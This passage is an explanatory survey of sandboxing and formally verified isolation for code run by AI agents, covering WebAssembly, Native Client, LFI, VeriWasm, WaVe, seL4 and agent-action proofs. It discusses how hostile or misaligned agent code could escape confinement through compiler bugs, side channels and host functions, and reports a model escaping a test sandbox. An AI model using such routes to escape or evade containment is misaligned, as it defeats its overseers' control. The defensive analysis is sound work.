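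Masking writes and jumps slowed programs by about 4% on average, and a call into an extension took about 1.1 microseconds. This masking is enough to contain buggy code, but it does not restrict reads, so a hostile extension could read secrets elsewhere in the process, such as an SSH key. Masking reads as well raised the average overhead to about 22% on one machine and 18% on the other.

### Native Client

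*Omniware*, by Lucco, Sharp and Wahbe, applied the technique to programs downloaded from the web, and Google later used it in the Chrome browser's Native Client. The x86 processors in most personal computers posed an extra problem because their instructions vary in length. If a program jumps into the middle of an instruction, the processor reads the remaining bytes as a different instruction, possibly a forbidden one that a checker reading from the start would miss.

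*Native Client* describes the solution, in which no instruction may cross a boundary between 32-byte blocks and the program must round a computed address down to the start of a block before jumping to it. A jump to address 77, for instance, goes to 64. The processor can then reach only instructions that the validator has examined. The validator, written in fewer than 600 C statements, also rejects instructions that make system calls. As in Wahbe and colleagues' design, the compilers remain outside the trusted computing base.

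Early tests with random and altered programs exposed critical defects in Native Client's validator, though later tests found no more. As a precaution, the designers put a second sandbox around the process to restrict its system calls. They considered Native Client unsuitable for programs that start other processes, open files directly or need unrestricted network access. Native Client programs were also machine code for one family of processors, so they could not run on others.

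### A small module and its validator

Engineers from the four major browser vendors designed WebAssembly to be portable. *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Haas, Rossberg and colleagues, 2017) explains that the browser receives code for an abstract machine and compiles it for whatever processor it has. In the paper's tests, nearly all benchmark programs took less than twice as long as native code. A runtime normally checks the code before compiling it but does not check the resulting machine code. The compiler is therefore part of the trusted computing base, as it was not in Native Client.

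A WebAssembly program comes as a module. This one adds two amounts from its memory and reports the total:

```
(module
  (import "host" "report" (func $report (param i32)))
  (memory (export "memory") 1)
  (func (export "total")
    i32.const 0
    i32.load
    i32.const 4
    i32.load
    i32.add
    call $report))
```

Instructions take their inputs from a stack of values and put their results on it. The first instruction pushes the number 0, and the second replaces it with the 32-bit integer stored at address 0. The next two do the same for address 4. The addition replaces the two integers with their sum, and the last instruction passes the sum to a function the host supplies.

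Before any code runs, the validator goes through it once and tracks the type of each value on the stack. The addition requires two 32-bit integers. Without the two instructions that fetch the second amount, the stack would hold only one, and the validator would reject the module. The validator also checks that every direct call refers to an existing function and that every branch leads to a permitted point within the same function. Haas and colleagues measured validation speeds of 75 to 150 MiB of code per second.

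The module's data are in its linear memory, a single array of bytes whose addresses start at 0. In the example, it has one page, or 64 KiB. The module's code, the runtime's data and the call stack, which records where each function should return, are stored outside this memory. No instruction can read or change a return address, so attackers cannot hijack the module by overwriting one, a common attack on ordinary programs.

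Some programs choose which function to call as they run. For example, Python evaluates `a + b` with one function for numbers and another for text. Native programs do this by jumping to an address stored in memory, which an attacker may be able to overwrite. A WebAssembly program instead supplies a position in a table of functions and the type of function it expects. If the position is empty or the type does not match, the runtime traps, which means it stops the module immediately.

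Imports are a module's only way to affect the outside world. The example imports only `report`, which accepts an integer, so it cannot request the SSH key. If customer records were in its memory, it could still leak them by calling `report` repeatedly, four bytes at a time. The host can limit this leak by accepting one call per run.

Haas and colleagues give a soundness result for these rules. A valid module finishes with values of the right types, traps, or runs forever, and it cannot access memory outside its own. The result applies to the language as defined, so it holds on a real machine only if the runtime implements the language correctly.

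### Why 8 GiB is enough

Memory instructions compute an address by adding an index, which the program calculates as it runs, to a constant offset written into the instruction. For example, to read the amount in a customer record, a program can use the record's starting position as the index and the amount's position within the record as the offset. Both are unsigned 32-bit numbers, and WebAssembly keeps their full 33-bit sum, so the address is always below 8 GiB.

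An index of 4,294,967,295 plus an offset of 16 is 4,294,967,311, but 32-bit arithmetic would wrap the sum to 15. If a runtime checked the wrapped sum and then used the full one, it would approve address 15 but access a byte beyond the 4 GiB mark. That byte could belong to another module or to the host.

The simplest protection is to compare the full sum with the size of the module's memory before every access. The developers of Wasmtime, a runtime for WebAssembly outside the browser, document a slowdown of 1.2 to 1.8 times from these checks. Most 64-bit runtimes avoid nearly all of them with a technique that Haas and colleagues describe. The runtime reserves 8 GiB of addresses for each module but makes only the module's actual memory accessible. Every sum falls within the reserved range, so an access outside the module's memory, such as one to 4,294,967,311, hits an inaccessible page. The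 processor then interrupts the program, and the runtime turns the interruption into a trap.

An eight-byte read at the highest possible address would extend six bytes past the reservation, but the processor would still stop it because its first two bytes are on an inaccessible page. The reservation takes up addresses but no physical memory. A Linux process on an x86 machine typically has 128 TiB of addresses, enough for about 16,000 such reservations.

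Wahbe and colleagues had used the same principle on a smaller scale. Offsets on one of their processors could not exceed 64 KB, so they left inaccessible pages at both ends of each segment and masked only the register, not the sum of the register and the offset.

Runtimes can also reserve a smaller address range. Wasmtime needs 4 GiB for the index plus a guard region at least as large as the offset. Large offsets are rare, so a 32 MiB guard covers almost every access, and the compiler adds explicit checks for the rest. Firefox uses a similar arrangement, according to its source code on Searchfox.

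Wasmtime also leaves 2 GiB of inaccessible addresses before each memory, in case its compiler mistakenly treats an index as a signed number. The index 4,294,967,295 would then mean −1, and the lowest possible index would be 2 GiB below the start of the memory. Wasmtime's *Security* lists this among the protections that matter only if the runtime has a bug.

WebAssembly now allows 64-bit memories for programs that need more than 4 GiB. A 64-bit index can exceed the processor's entire address space, so the runtime cannot reserve enough addresses to cover every possible index. Döllerer and Engelke (2024) report that runtimes therefore check each access explicitly. These checks slow the program, and the compiler has to produce a correct one every time, including for address calculations that overflow 64 bits. The monthly report does not need such a large memory. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, a copy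 of a security notice for that runtime, states that 64-bit memories are on by default and that operators can turn them off.

### Handles for files

The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of host functions for files, clocks, random numbers and network connections. A module can use only the resources that the host grants it, and it accesses each one through a handle, which is a number that stands for an open folder, file or connection. This design is called capability-based, though it has little to do with Linux capabilities.

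Suppose the developer compiles the program that totals the records to WebAssembly and grants it the records folder. It opens a file like this:

1. Before the module starts, the runtime opens the folder and enters it in a table of handles.
2. The module calls the function for opening files, with the folder's handle and a relative path such as `march.csv`.
3. The host function reads the path from linear memory and follows it from the granted folder. If the path leads outside the folder, the call fails.
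4. Otherwise, the host function opens the file with an ordinary system call and returns a new handle.

The module can make up a handle number, but the runtime looks it up in the module's own table, which has no entry for the home directory. As with gVisor's mounts, this protection ends if the developer grants the module access to that directory.

Unlike a seccomp filter, the host function can read the path, but it then has to avoid the races over paths and symbolic links that Garfinkel described.

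Every host function is part of the trusted computing base, because it is ordinary code that runs with the host process's permissions and no validator restricts it. For example, an application might offer a `run_tool` function that passes text to a shell so that the agent can use Git. Hostile code could use that function to print the SSH key without breaking any of WebAssembly's memory or type rules. Haas and colleagues treat the effects of host functions as outside the language's rules.

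Even a host function with a narrow purpose may need complicated code. WebAssembly's basic functions exchange only numbers, so a host function that receives text has to find it in linear memory and check its length and encoding. According to Wasmtime's documentation, WASI relies on the component model, a standard for passing richer data between modules and the host. With the component model, each application doesn't have to write its own conversions, but the shared conversion code becomes part of the trusted computing base.

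### Running Python inside a module

Developers can run Python in WebAssembly by compiling the interpreter and leaving the Python code as it is. Pyodide is a WebAssembly version of CPython, the standard interpreter. The snippet is text in the module's linear memory that the interpreter reads and executes, so the validator checks the interpreter but not the snippet.

NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* recommends Pyodide for web applications that use model-written Python to draw charts. The application sends the user a page containing Pyodide and the code, which then runs in the user's browser instead of on the application's server. Malicious code then cannot take over the server or reach other users' data there. NVIDIA considers this more robust than searching the code for forbidden words, and lighter than a virtual machine.

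Here the browser limits what the code can do. Pyodide gives Python code access to the page's JavaScript functions, including those that send web requests. The browser does not let the page open the SSH key, but a snippet with access to the customer records could send them to an outside server unless the page's security policy blocks the connection. The developer could restrict the code further by running an interpreter outside the browser, with no network functions among its imports.

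Many of an agent's ordinary tasks do not work in Pyodide:

- **Native packages.** Many Python packages contain compiled C code. Pyodide's installer, micropip, can supply WebAssembly versions of many of them, but it cannot use a package that exists only as machine code for Linux.
- **Subprocesses.** Python code cannot start Git, a shell or a database server as a separate program.
- **Build tools.** Compilers, task runners and most package managers are native programs that start others.

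In NVIDIA's example, malicious code fails because a hacking package it needs is missing. This offers little security, because an attacker can write code that does not need the package. Protection comes from limiting what the code can reach if it does run.

In the monthly report, micropip might handle the installation stage. It unpacks ready-built packages without running their installation scripts, so a hostile package's code cannot run until other code imports it. The test stage would fail if a test started a server or a shell command. Pyodide suits the stage that totals the records, if the package has a compatible version. Checking the total needs only a few instructions and one imported function, so it could be a separate module without Python. The developer could use WebAssembly for totalling and checking, and a microVM for the tests.

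### The runtime's trusted computing base

For the claim that a module cannot read the SSH key, the trusted computing base includes the following.

| Component | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Validator | Reject code that breaks the type or control-flow rules |
| Compiler | Produce machine code that keeps to those rules |
| Runtime | Set up memories and tables, and stop the module after a trap |
| Host functions | Limit the module to the files and services it may use |
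| Operating system | Protect the reserved memory and correctly carry out the host functions' system calls |
| Processor | Catch accesses to inaccessible pages |

The Python interpreter and the installed package stay outside the trusted computing base, as in other sandboxes. The host kernel stays inside it, but hostile code can reach little of the kernel. The module that imports only `report` cannot make a system call, so it can reach the kernel only indirectly, for example through a page fault or whatever `report` does.

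A compiler bug, however, may give the hostile code all the permissions of the runtime process. Putting the runtime inside a process sandbox or a microVM limits the damage, as Native Client's second sandbox did.

*Security and Correctness in Wasmtime* (2022) acknowledges that the isolation holds only if the runtime is implemented correctly. Compiler errors have broken memory confinement in WebAssembly runtimes. The Bytecode Alliance, which develops Wasmtime, disclosed the largest recent batch of flaws in *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026). It lists 12 advisories, three times as many as in all of 2025, and rates two of them critical. Six of the 12 flaws were in Wasmtime's two compilers, and three were in the component model's handling of text. Neither critical flaw affected Wasmtime's main compiler on x86-64 processors, the combination that production systems have used most.

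Wasmtime's developers found 11 of the flaws during a three-week search with language models. The jump in numbers therefore reflects a more thorough search and does not show that the code had become worse, but years of careful work had still left serious errors in place. The developers found no new security flaws after the second week, but by Anderson's argument that cannot prove that none remain. Attackers may also have similar tools.

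Wasmtime already used a memory-safe language, continuous testing with random inputs and formal verification of part of a compiler, but the verified model was out of date when one of the critical errors entered the code. Projects such as VeriWasm, WaVe and vWasm have applied machine-checked proofs to other parts of WebAssembly systems.

### A safe host with an unsafe module

Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel (2020), in *Everything Old is New Again*, distinguish host security, which protects the machine from a malicious module, from binary security, which protects a benign module from malicious input. Haas and colleagues had written that a faulty or exploited program can at worst "make a mess of the data in its own memory". Lehmann and colleagues respond that this overlooks important risks, because the module's own data may determine the calls it makes to the host.

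Linear memory lacks protections that native programs have. Native programs can mark constants as read-only and put inaccessible pages between different kinds of data, and the operating system usually places their data at unpredictable addresses. In a module, every byte of linear memory is writable, and a write that overruns one area can silently change the next. If a C library in the module has such a bug, a malformed customer record might alter a file name that the program later passes to a host function. The runtime would then carry out a valid request that the program's author never intended.

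A hostile snippet already controls its module, so only host security can protect the SSH key. Binary security matters when the developer trusts the program but not its data. It also matters when a package and a snippet run in the same interpreter, because they share one linear memory. The developer can separate them by running each in its own module with its own memory and imports.

### A "mathematically secure sandbox"?

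*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a system for AI agents that trade in financial markets. A language model translates a firm's rules into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and a trade goes ahead only if Lean can prove that it complies. The agent's tools and the checker run in WebAssembly, which Rashie calls a "mathematically secure sandbox", citing a blog post about ways to sandbox code.

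Haas and colleagues' soundness result for WebAssembly rules out stray memory accesses by any valid module. Containers have no comparable result and, as Rashie points out, they expose the host kernel to hostile code. But the soundness result assumes a correct implementation, and it doesn't cover host functions or timing. Wasmtime's two critical flaws in 2026 were errors in the translation to machine code, so they did not contradict the result.

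WebAssembly's protected call stack makes it impossible to hijack control flow by overwriting return addresses, provided the runtime is correct. Rashie also calls control-flow hijacking "mathematically impossible" for this reason, but WebAssembly's *Security* states that an attacker can still hijack a module through its indirect calls. The type check on these calls allows any function in the table with the expected type, even if the program's author meant to call a different one. In the programs that Lehmann and colleagues examined, about half of all functions were reachable through indirect calls that take their target from linear memory.

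Rashie's paper also claims that even if an attacker gets a false rule past the translation step, the result stays trapped in the sandbox. But the system is built to place trades, so if the false rule permits a forbidden trade, Lean approves the trade and the gateway sends it to the market without any breach of WebAssembly's limits. The firm therefore needs assurance about which trades the code can make, in addition to what the mathematics can support about which memory it can access.

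### Can a module learn nothing from its surroundings?

A bolder argument appears in the forum post *I’ve updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*. "Boxing" an AI system means isolating it from the outside world. The post predicts "0 probability" that an AI in an improved version of WebAssembly could learn anything through side channels. For example, it could not learn virology unless somebody put virology in its data. The argument has three steps:

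1. The operator curates the data so that they reveal nothing unwanted about the outside world.
2. The sandbox removes clocks, networking and randomness, so that the program's results depend only on its data.
3. Only random hardware errors remain, and nobody can learn anything from random bits.

The second step is sound as a statement about an ideal machine. If a program's results depend only on its inputs, running it on a busier computer or next to a secret cannot change what it computes. WebAssembly is also closer to this ideal than ordinary machine code. Haas and colleagues found only three sources of variation in its original version:

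- Some invalid arithmetic results have bit patterns that differ between processors.
- A request for more memory can fail if the host has none to spare.
- Host functions can return anything.

Neither of the first two is random in the way the third step requires. The bit patterns can reveal what kind of processor the host has, and a failed request reveals that the host is short of memory. A designer could remove both by fixing the bit patterns and setting aside each module's memory in advance. Host functions are harder to deal with because useful programs depend on them.

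Clocks matter because of Spectre, a family of attacks on processors. A processor often predicts the outcome of a check and continues before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but data it fetched can stay in its cache, a small, fast memory. Timing its own reads may let a program recover those data, even if the check should have blocked access to them. WebAssembly's rules specify the results of instructions but not how long they take, so a module that complies with them can still be used to extract secret data from outside its memory.

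Runtimes can make such leaks harder but have not eliminated them. Wasmtime limits what the processor can do when it wrongly predicts some branches and indirect calls, but its documentation describes these defences as basic. WebAssembly's security page lists timing attacks among the remaining dangers. In a Bytecode Alliance chat about leaks between customers, one participant argued that a practical attack would need many precisely timed requests, and that the attacker's next module might run elsewhere in memory or in another process. These obstacles would probably slow a leak but don't rule one out.

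Removing the clock function is not enough, because a program can measure time in other ways. Two threads that share memory can make a clock if one counts while the other works. A server's reply or a file's modification date may also contain the time. The forum post addresses some of these methods by forbidding networking and calling for strict control over parallel work. An actual module would also need an implementation free of errors that let variation back in.

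The conditions are also too strict for most agents. A coding agent has to read README files, error messages and packages that nobody has curated, and it often needs the network. The program that totals the customer records could come much closer to meeting them, since the launcher can supply the records and the report's date as fixed inputs and give it no access to a clock.

Even then, the argument covers only what the program can learn. Code without a clock can still reveal information through its own running time, which is one of Lampson's covert channels. For a short job like the monthly report, the host can largely close this channel by releasing the total only after a fixed time and running the module on a processor core that no other program shares.

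## Machine-checked isolation and what it leaves trusted

A checker like Native Client's validator can also remove a WebAssembly compiler from the trusted computing base. The checker itself must then be correct, but it is small enough that developers can try to prove it is. In formal verification, people write a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program must guarantee, and a computer checks every step of a proof that the program meets it. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases somebody tried, the proof covers every case the specification describes. Such proofs are the closest anyone has come to meeting Anderson's demand for a mechanism small enough to analyze completely. They still depend on the specification, a model of the machine, the software that checks the proof, and every component the proof leaves out.

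### Checking machine code one instruction at a time

Yedidia (2024) introduced Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), which confines programs on ARM64 processors, the kind in most phones and recent Macs. Each sandbox gets 4 GiB of addresses inside a larger process. The compiler reserves register x21, which always holds the address where the sandbox starts, and x18, which holds the address the program is about to use.

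Suppose a hostile package tries to read an SSH key that the surrounding process has loaded at address 2 35001234 in hexadecimal. The package has put that address in register x5, and its sandbox starts at 7 00000000. The compiler turns the read into two instructions:

```
add x18, x21, w5, uxtw
ldr x0, [x18]
```

The register w5 is the lower 32 bits of x5, which are 35001234. The first instruction adds them to the start of the sandbox and puts the result, 7 35001234, in x18. The second reads from that address, which is inside the sandbox, so the package gets some of its own data instead of the key.

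Before the program runs, a verifier compares each instruction with a list of permitted ones. With a few exceptions, the rules are as follows:

- No instruction may change x21.
- Only an addition of the form shown above may change x18.
- Every read or write must take its address from x18.

The verifier would reject `ldr x0, [x5]`, which reads directly from the address in x5, and `mov x21, x5`, which would move the start of the sandbox. Neither check depends on what x5 contains or the order in which the instructions will run. As in Wahbe and colleagues' design, the address register always holds a safe address, and the compiler stays outside the trusted computing base.

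### A proof for every permitted instruction

A list of permitted instructions can be wrong. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) report in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* that earlier versions of LFI permitted instructions that changed registers in ways the developers had not expected. They therefore set out to prove that the list was safe.

They began with an invariant, a condition that must hold before and after every instruction. In the simpler of LFI's two memory layouts, it has four parts:

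1. x21 holds the start of the sandbox.
2. x18 and the stack pointer, which marks the program's place in its working memory, are inside the sandbox or within 128 MiB of it.
3. The next instruction is inside the sandbox.
4. The register for return addresses points into the sandbox or to one of three entry points of the LFI runtime, the trusted code that serves the program's requests.

For each permitted instruction, they proved that if the invariant holds beforehand, the instruction cannot successfully access memory outside the sandbox. They also proved that the invariant still holds afterwards unless the program has stopped. A program that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one, however long it runs.

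The 128 MiB margin is needed because one instruction can read through the stack pointer and then move it past the edge of the sandbox. The runtime leaves 4 GiB of addresses unusable on each side of the sandbox, so the next read through that pointer stops the program before the pointer can move further.

Every ARM64 instruction is 32 bits long, so there are only about 4.3 billion (2^32) possible instructions. Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran the verifier on all of them, and an automatic solver checked each one the verifier accepted. This took a 160-core machine about 20 hours for each memory layout. The only part of the proof that a person had to write was the invariant, which is about 20 lines long. The work exposed gaps in LFI's written specification, including how programs call the runtime. Once the researchers settled these points, they found no errors in the verifier.

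The proof still relies on ARM's formal description of its processors, the tools that interpret that description, the solver and the LFI runtime. It does not cover race conditions between threads, or LFI on Intel and AMD processors, where the verifier has to permit whole sequences of instructions and there are far too many sequences to check one by one.

In Yedidia's tests, LFI slowed the compatible SPEC 2017 benchmarks by about 7%. It may also suit some packages that do not work in Pyodide. According to the LLVM compiler project's documentation, LFI can sandbox nearly all existing C and C++ libraries once they are recompiled. A package available only as ordinary machine code would normally fail the check.

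### Checking the output of an optimizing compiler

LFI's designers, like Native Client's, chose rules that make code easy to check. *Rocksalt* provided a formally verified checker for Native Client that was smaller and faster than Google's own. WebAssembly compilers are harder to check because they rearrange code after inserting safety checks. They may move a check out of a loop or remove one that an earlier check makes unnecessary.

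Johnson, Thien and colleagues, in *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (2021, Russian for "trust, but verify"), present VeriWasm, a checker for the x86-64 machine code that a WebAssembly compiler named Lucet produces. It tracks what the code has established about each register. The following function reads from the module's memory:

```
mov eax, eax
mov rsi, [rdi + rax + 0x48]
```

At the start of the function, VeriWasm assumes that rdi holds the start of the module's memory and that rax is unknown. The first instruction copies the lower half of rax onto itself, which on x86-64 also sets the upper half to zero, so VeriWasm marks rax as less than 2^32. The second instruction reads from the address rdi + rax + 0x48. Both rax and the constant are below 2^32, so the address falls within the 8 GiB that Lucet reserves for the module. If an optimization had wrongly removed the first instruction, rax would still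 be unknown at the read, and VeriWasm would reject the module.

VeriWasm also checks the assumption about rdi, by requiring it to hold the right value whenever one function calls another. After each call, it treats the other registers as unknown, in case the called function changed them. An early version lacked both rules, which Johnson and colleagues discovered when they tried to prove the analysis correct in Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs.

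VeriWasm is about 3,000 lines of Rust, and its formal model and proof are about 1,800 lines of Coq. By comparison, Johnson and colleagues cite about 100,000 lines of Coq and six person-years for the proof of CompCert, a verified C compiler. VeriWasm's proof is much smaller because it shows only that the output is safe, whereas CompCert's shows that the compiler translates programs correctly.

VeriWasm adds nothing to a program's running time. It accepted all 119 real modules in the evaluation, taking 1.7 seconds for the median module and about three minutes for the slowest. These delays would be a nuisance if an agent compiled every snippet to WebAssembly, but if the snippets are in Python, one check of the interpreter covers all of them.

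The proof does not cover the disassembler, which turns bytes back into instructions, or the step that translates those instructions into VeriWasm's simplified model. It also leaves out the WebAssembly runtime.

### Verifying the compiler's last step

In *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*, Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022) build the isolation guarantee into the compiler. Their first compiler, vWasm, has three stages. The first translates WebAssembly into a simpler language and can contain bugs without breaking this guarantee. The second adds the sandbox's checks, and the researchers proved it correct in F\*, a language for verified programs. The third, which users have to trust, prints the result as assembly code.

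The theorem applies to any input, including malicious code. A safe state is one in which the program has never accessed forbidden memory, and a program that starts in a safe state stays in one after any number of steps. The theorem does not guarantee that the program does what its author intended. An access outside the module's memory may wrap around and damage the module's own data, as in Wahbe and colleagues' design. In the monthly report, this could produce a wrong total, but it could not let the program steal an SSH key.

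Writing vWasm took about two person-years. Its trusted parts include about 2,100 lines that describe the processor and about 1,500 lines for the printer, along with the proof tools and the assembler. The programs it compiled ran 3.5 to 7.5 times slower than those from other compilers. Removing the sandbox's checks changed the running time by only 0.2%, so they did not cause the slowdown. Bosamiya and colleagues attribute it to the compiler's simple first stage, which they could improve without new proofs.

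The second compiler, rWasm, took one person-month to develop. It translates WebAssembly into Rust and forbids the Rust features that can bypass the language's memory protections. The Rust compiler rejects any program that breaks those rules, so rWasm itself does not have to be trusted. Programs compiled with rWasm ran on average 3% to 26% slower than on three fast WebAssembly runtimes, and a fourth runtime was almost twice as fast.

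rWasm's trusted computing base includes the whole Rust compiler, which is large and has no formal proof. Bosamiya and colleagues argue that the compiler is trustworthy because it is heavily used and the Rust team treats safety errors promptly. That record is weaker evidence than the evidence for vWasm's sandboxing stage, but a company might still reasonably choose rWasm because it is much faster and easier to maintain.

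### Files and network connections

VeriWasm and vWasm prove that code stays within its memory, but they trust the host functions that open files and connections for it. *WaVe* (Johnson, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) verifies those functions as well. It describes a runtime in which eight functions handled file paths correctly, but another checked a path and then passed the unchecked version to the operating system.

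WaVe is a WASI runtime whose developers wrote down separately what each system call can do and what the policy permits. For example, the description of the file-reading system call states that the kernel may write a given number of bytes at a given address, and the policy requires every such write to fall within the module's memory. During compilation, a tool called Prusti tries to prove that no host function can break the policy, whatever arguments the module supplies, and compilation fails if Prusti cannot prove this.

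The policy also limits each module to one folder and to a list of network addresses. WaVe replaces symbolic links with the paths they point to before it checks whether a path leaves the folder, and the proof covers this replacement.

The proof assumes that no other program uses the folder while the module runs. Otherwise, another program could change a link after WaVe has checked it, which is the race that Garfinkel described. A project folder that is also open in the developer's editor violates this assumption, so the developer should give the module its own copy.

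WaVe has about 7,300 lines of Rust. Users have to trust 43 lines of policy and 567 lines that describe the operating system, as well as Prusti and the kernel. In tests, WaVe was about as fast as Wasmtime and often faster.

| System | What a computer checked | Still trusted, besides the kernel and processor | Cost when programs run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFI, with the 2025 proof | The list of permitted ARM64 instructions | ARM's description of its processors, proof tools, LFI runtime | About 7% |
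| VeriWasm | The analysis that accepts or rejects compiled modules | Disassembler, translation into the model, proof tool, WebAssembly runtime | None |
| vWasm | The stage that adds the sandbox's checks | Processor model, printer, assembler, proof tools, host functions | 3.5 to 7.5 times slower than other compilers |
| rWasm | The memory safety of the generated Rust code | Rust compiler, host functions | 3% to 26% compared with three fast runtimes |
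| WaVe | The runtime's use of memory, files and connections | Policy, description of the operating system, proof tool, compiler for the modules | About the same as Wasmtime |

A system that combined a verified checker with a verified runtime would cover most of the code between a module and the kernel. The existing pieces are not yet easy to combine, because VeriWasm checks only Lucet's output, the LFI proof applies to a different kind of program, and Wasmtime's developers have verified only part of a compiler.

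### seL4 and the kernel underneath

All these systems still depend on the host kernel being correct, and nobody has verified Linux as a whole. The best-known verified kernel is seL4, a microkernel that handles memory protection, scheduling and messages between programs, and leaves files, networking and most device drivers to ordinary processes. In 2009, Klein and colleagues announced a machine-checked proof that its C code behaves as its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, for about 8,700 lines of C.

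Later proofs established that seL4 enforces its access rules, so a program can read or change another's data only if it has permission. For some processors, researchers also proved that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. The original proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of hand-written assembly were correct. It did not cover timing leaks.

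Python, Git and package managers make Linux system calls, which seL4 does not provide, so developers usually run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4. The SSH key can then stay in a second virtual machine, where hostile code that takes over the first machine's Linux kernel still cannot read it.

The agent also needs a disk, a network connection and a copy of the project, which must come from other programs such as device drivers, software that imitates devices for the virtual machine, and a service that moves files in and out. Some devices can write directly to memory, so the hardware must restrict which memory they reach. For the claim that the agent cannot read the SSH key, the trusted computing base includes every component that can access both virtual machines. The seL4 proof guarantees that these components can interact only as their permissions allow, but somebody still has to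 choose the permissions and show that the components work. Airlock's supervisor machine would need similar services even if seL4 replaced its Linux kernel.

### Proving which actions an agent can take

Some researchers verify the software that carries out an agent's requests instead of the sandbox around the agent's code. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The agent is limited to four kinds of action, and a policy allows it to read files only within one workspace folder, call only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps.

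The proof, written in the verification language Dafny, treats the model as a function that may return any action at all. It therefore holds for a misaligned model, a confused one, or one that follows instructions from a hostile README file. Its structure is as follows:

1. An abstract system enforces the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
2. Every step of the actual dispatch loop, as modelled in Dafny, matches a step of the abstract system.
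3. If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the matching real one.

The framework therefore never carries out a forbidden action, provided everything the agent does passes through it. Moon and Varshney call this condition "effect exclusivity".

If the agent in the monthly-report example asked to read the SSH key with the framework's file-reading action, the framework would refuse. But the agent also has to run a Python snippet, which can open files without going through the framework. The proof guarantees that the agent can start Python only if Python is an approved tool, but it doesn't cover what the snippet does next. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that an action for running arbitrary code makes the guarantee only as strong as whatever confines that code, and they recommend a sandbox beneath the framework.

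Moon and Varshney rank their "universal" guarantee above the "empirical" one of ordinary sandboxes. The ranking is fair for an agent that only reads approved files and sends approved requests, but it is misleading for a coding agent, because a hostile package does most of its damage through the one action whose internals the proof does not cover. Moon and Varshney say that the sandbox, the kernel and the hardware underneath have had audits but no proof.

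A prototype of formal confinement closes this gap by requiring a proof for every program the model writes. The user states in Lean what must be true before and after the program runs, and the model must submit each program with a proof that it meets these conditions. The prototype uses a toy programming language that cannot call other programs, so it satisfies Lampson's rules for confinement almost automatically. Doing the same for the Python snippet would require a formal description of the interpreter, its packages and the system calls they make.

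### Searching sandbox code for arithmetic errors

A developer who cannot verify a whole sandbox might at least rule out one common kind of bug. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had escaped from a sandbox in a test of whether it could. In response, *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) presents COBALT, a tool that uses the automatic solver Z3 to search for arithmetic errors in C and C++ code.

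One such error occurs when a program calculates how much memory to reserve. Suppose each item needs 16 bytes and the program stores the total as a 32-bit number. For 268,435,456 items, the total is 2^32, which wraps around to 0, so the program reserves almost no memory and then writes past the end of it. Z3 can find a number of items that causes this. If the program first rejects anything above 268,435,455 items, the total is at most 2^32 − 16, and Z3 can prove that the calculation never wraps.

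COBALT found possible errors in four widely used projects, and the developers of one, the encryption library wolfSSL, merged a fix, which shows that the tool can find real mistakes. But Blain tested short extracts of the arithmetic, so checks elsewhere in a program might make an apparent error harmless. Blain did not measure how many errors the tool misses and had no access to the code of the Mythos sandbox. Since Anthropic has not said what kind of flaw the model used, nobody outside the company can tell whether COBALT would have found it. Even a perfect search for arithmetic errors would miss a wrong permission or a race between two threads.

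### When the specification is wrong

A correct proof can still establish the wrong property if its specification is wrong. VeriWasm missed a flaw that let code escape the sandbox in both Wasmtime and Lucet. Bosamiya and colleagues explain that VeriWasm's specification handled signed numbers incorrectly, so the analysis accepted code that was unsafe on a real processor.

A specification can also be so weak that every program satisfies it. One of Blain's checks on wolfSSL is meant to confirm that the corrected code cannot overflow. In effect, it uses Z3 to test whether a 32-bit number can be greater than the largest 32-bit number, which is impossible whether or not the code has been corrected. The correction is sound because C defines the result of the operation it uses, but the check does not show this.

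Supporters of verification reply that people can review a short specification much more thoroughly than a long program. This argument works well for WaVe's policy, because a security engineer can read its 43 lines in a few minutes and debate each one, which nobody can do with 7,300 lines of runtime code. The policy is also in one place, so a correction applies to every host function at once.

However, the short statement depends on longer ones. WaVe's policy relies on 567 lines describing the operating system, and vWasm's theorem relies on about 2,100 lines describing the processor. VeriWasm's mistake was in this kind of supporting detail, and someone reading only its four main safety properties would not have noticed it, so reviewers also need tests. WaVe's developers tested their description with large numbers of random calls and found no errors.

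Omissions in a specification are harder to find than mistakes, because a reviewer has to think of something the specification doesn't mention. For example, WaVe's policy does not restrict access to clocks, which matters if timing attacks are a concern. Its developers say so and explain how to add a rule. Before a specification can support a claim about an agent, somebody has to check which dangers in the threat model it doesn't cover.

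### The cost of AI-written proofs

Verification has been rare mainly because proofs took years to write, but language models can now write some of them. Moon and Varshney used Claude models to produce the specification, the model of the PocketFlow framework and the proof for two small agents. Each of four runs used between 1.6 million and 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and Dafny checked each part of the finished proofs in under three seconds. PocketFlow is far simpler than a compiler or a kernel, so these figures cannot be compared directly with vWasm's two person-years. They do suggest that the effort of writing a proof is no longer a good reason to leave small components unverified.

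Like LFI's compiler, a model that writes a proof does not have to be trusted, because its output is checked. A correct proof checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, so even a deceptive model could not get a false theorem accepted.

A model could write a useless specification. Moon and Varshney tried to prevent this by having a model write the safety property without access to the framework's code, so it could not just describe what the code already did. They then tested each specification with deliberately broken proofs, which Dafny had to reject. In one comparison, they let the model read the code. The agent being verified did not fit their template, and the model left a field for recording the agent's actions empty. The safety property held for every recorded action because there were none. The specification passed all the tests, and Dafny accepted the proof.

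People therefore still have to review specifications, but they can leave more of the proof to machines. This may help most with maintenance. Wasmtime's verified model fell out of date because the compiler kept changing, and a project that can generate proofs easily could require a new one with each change. LFI's developers can already repeat their proof without a language model, though each memory layout takes about 20 hours on a large machine.

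## Measured comparisons of isolation platforms

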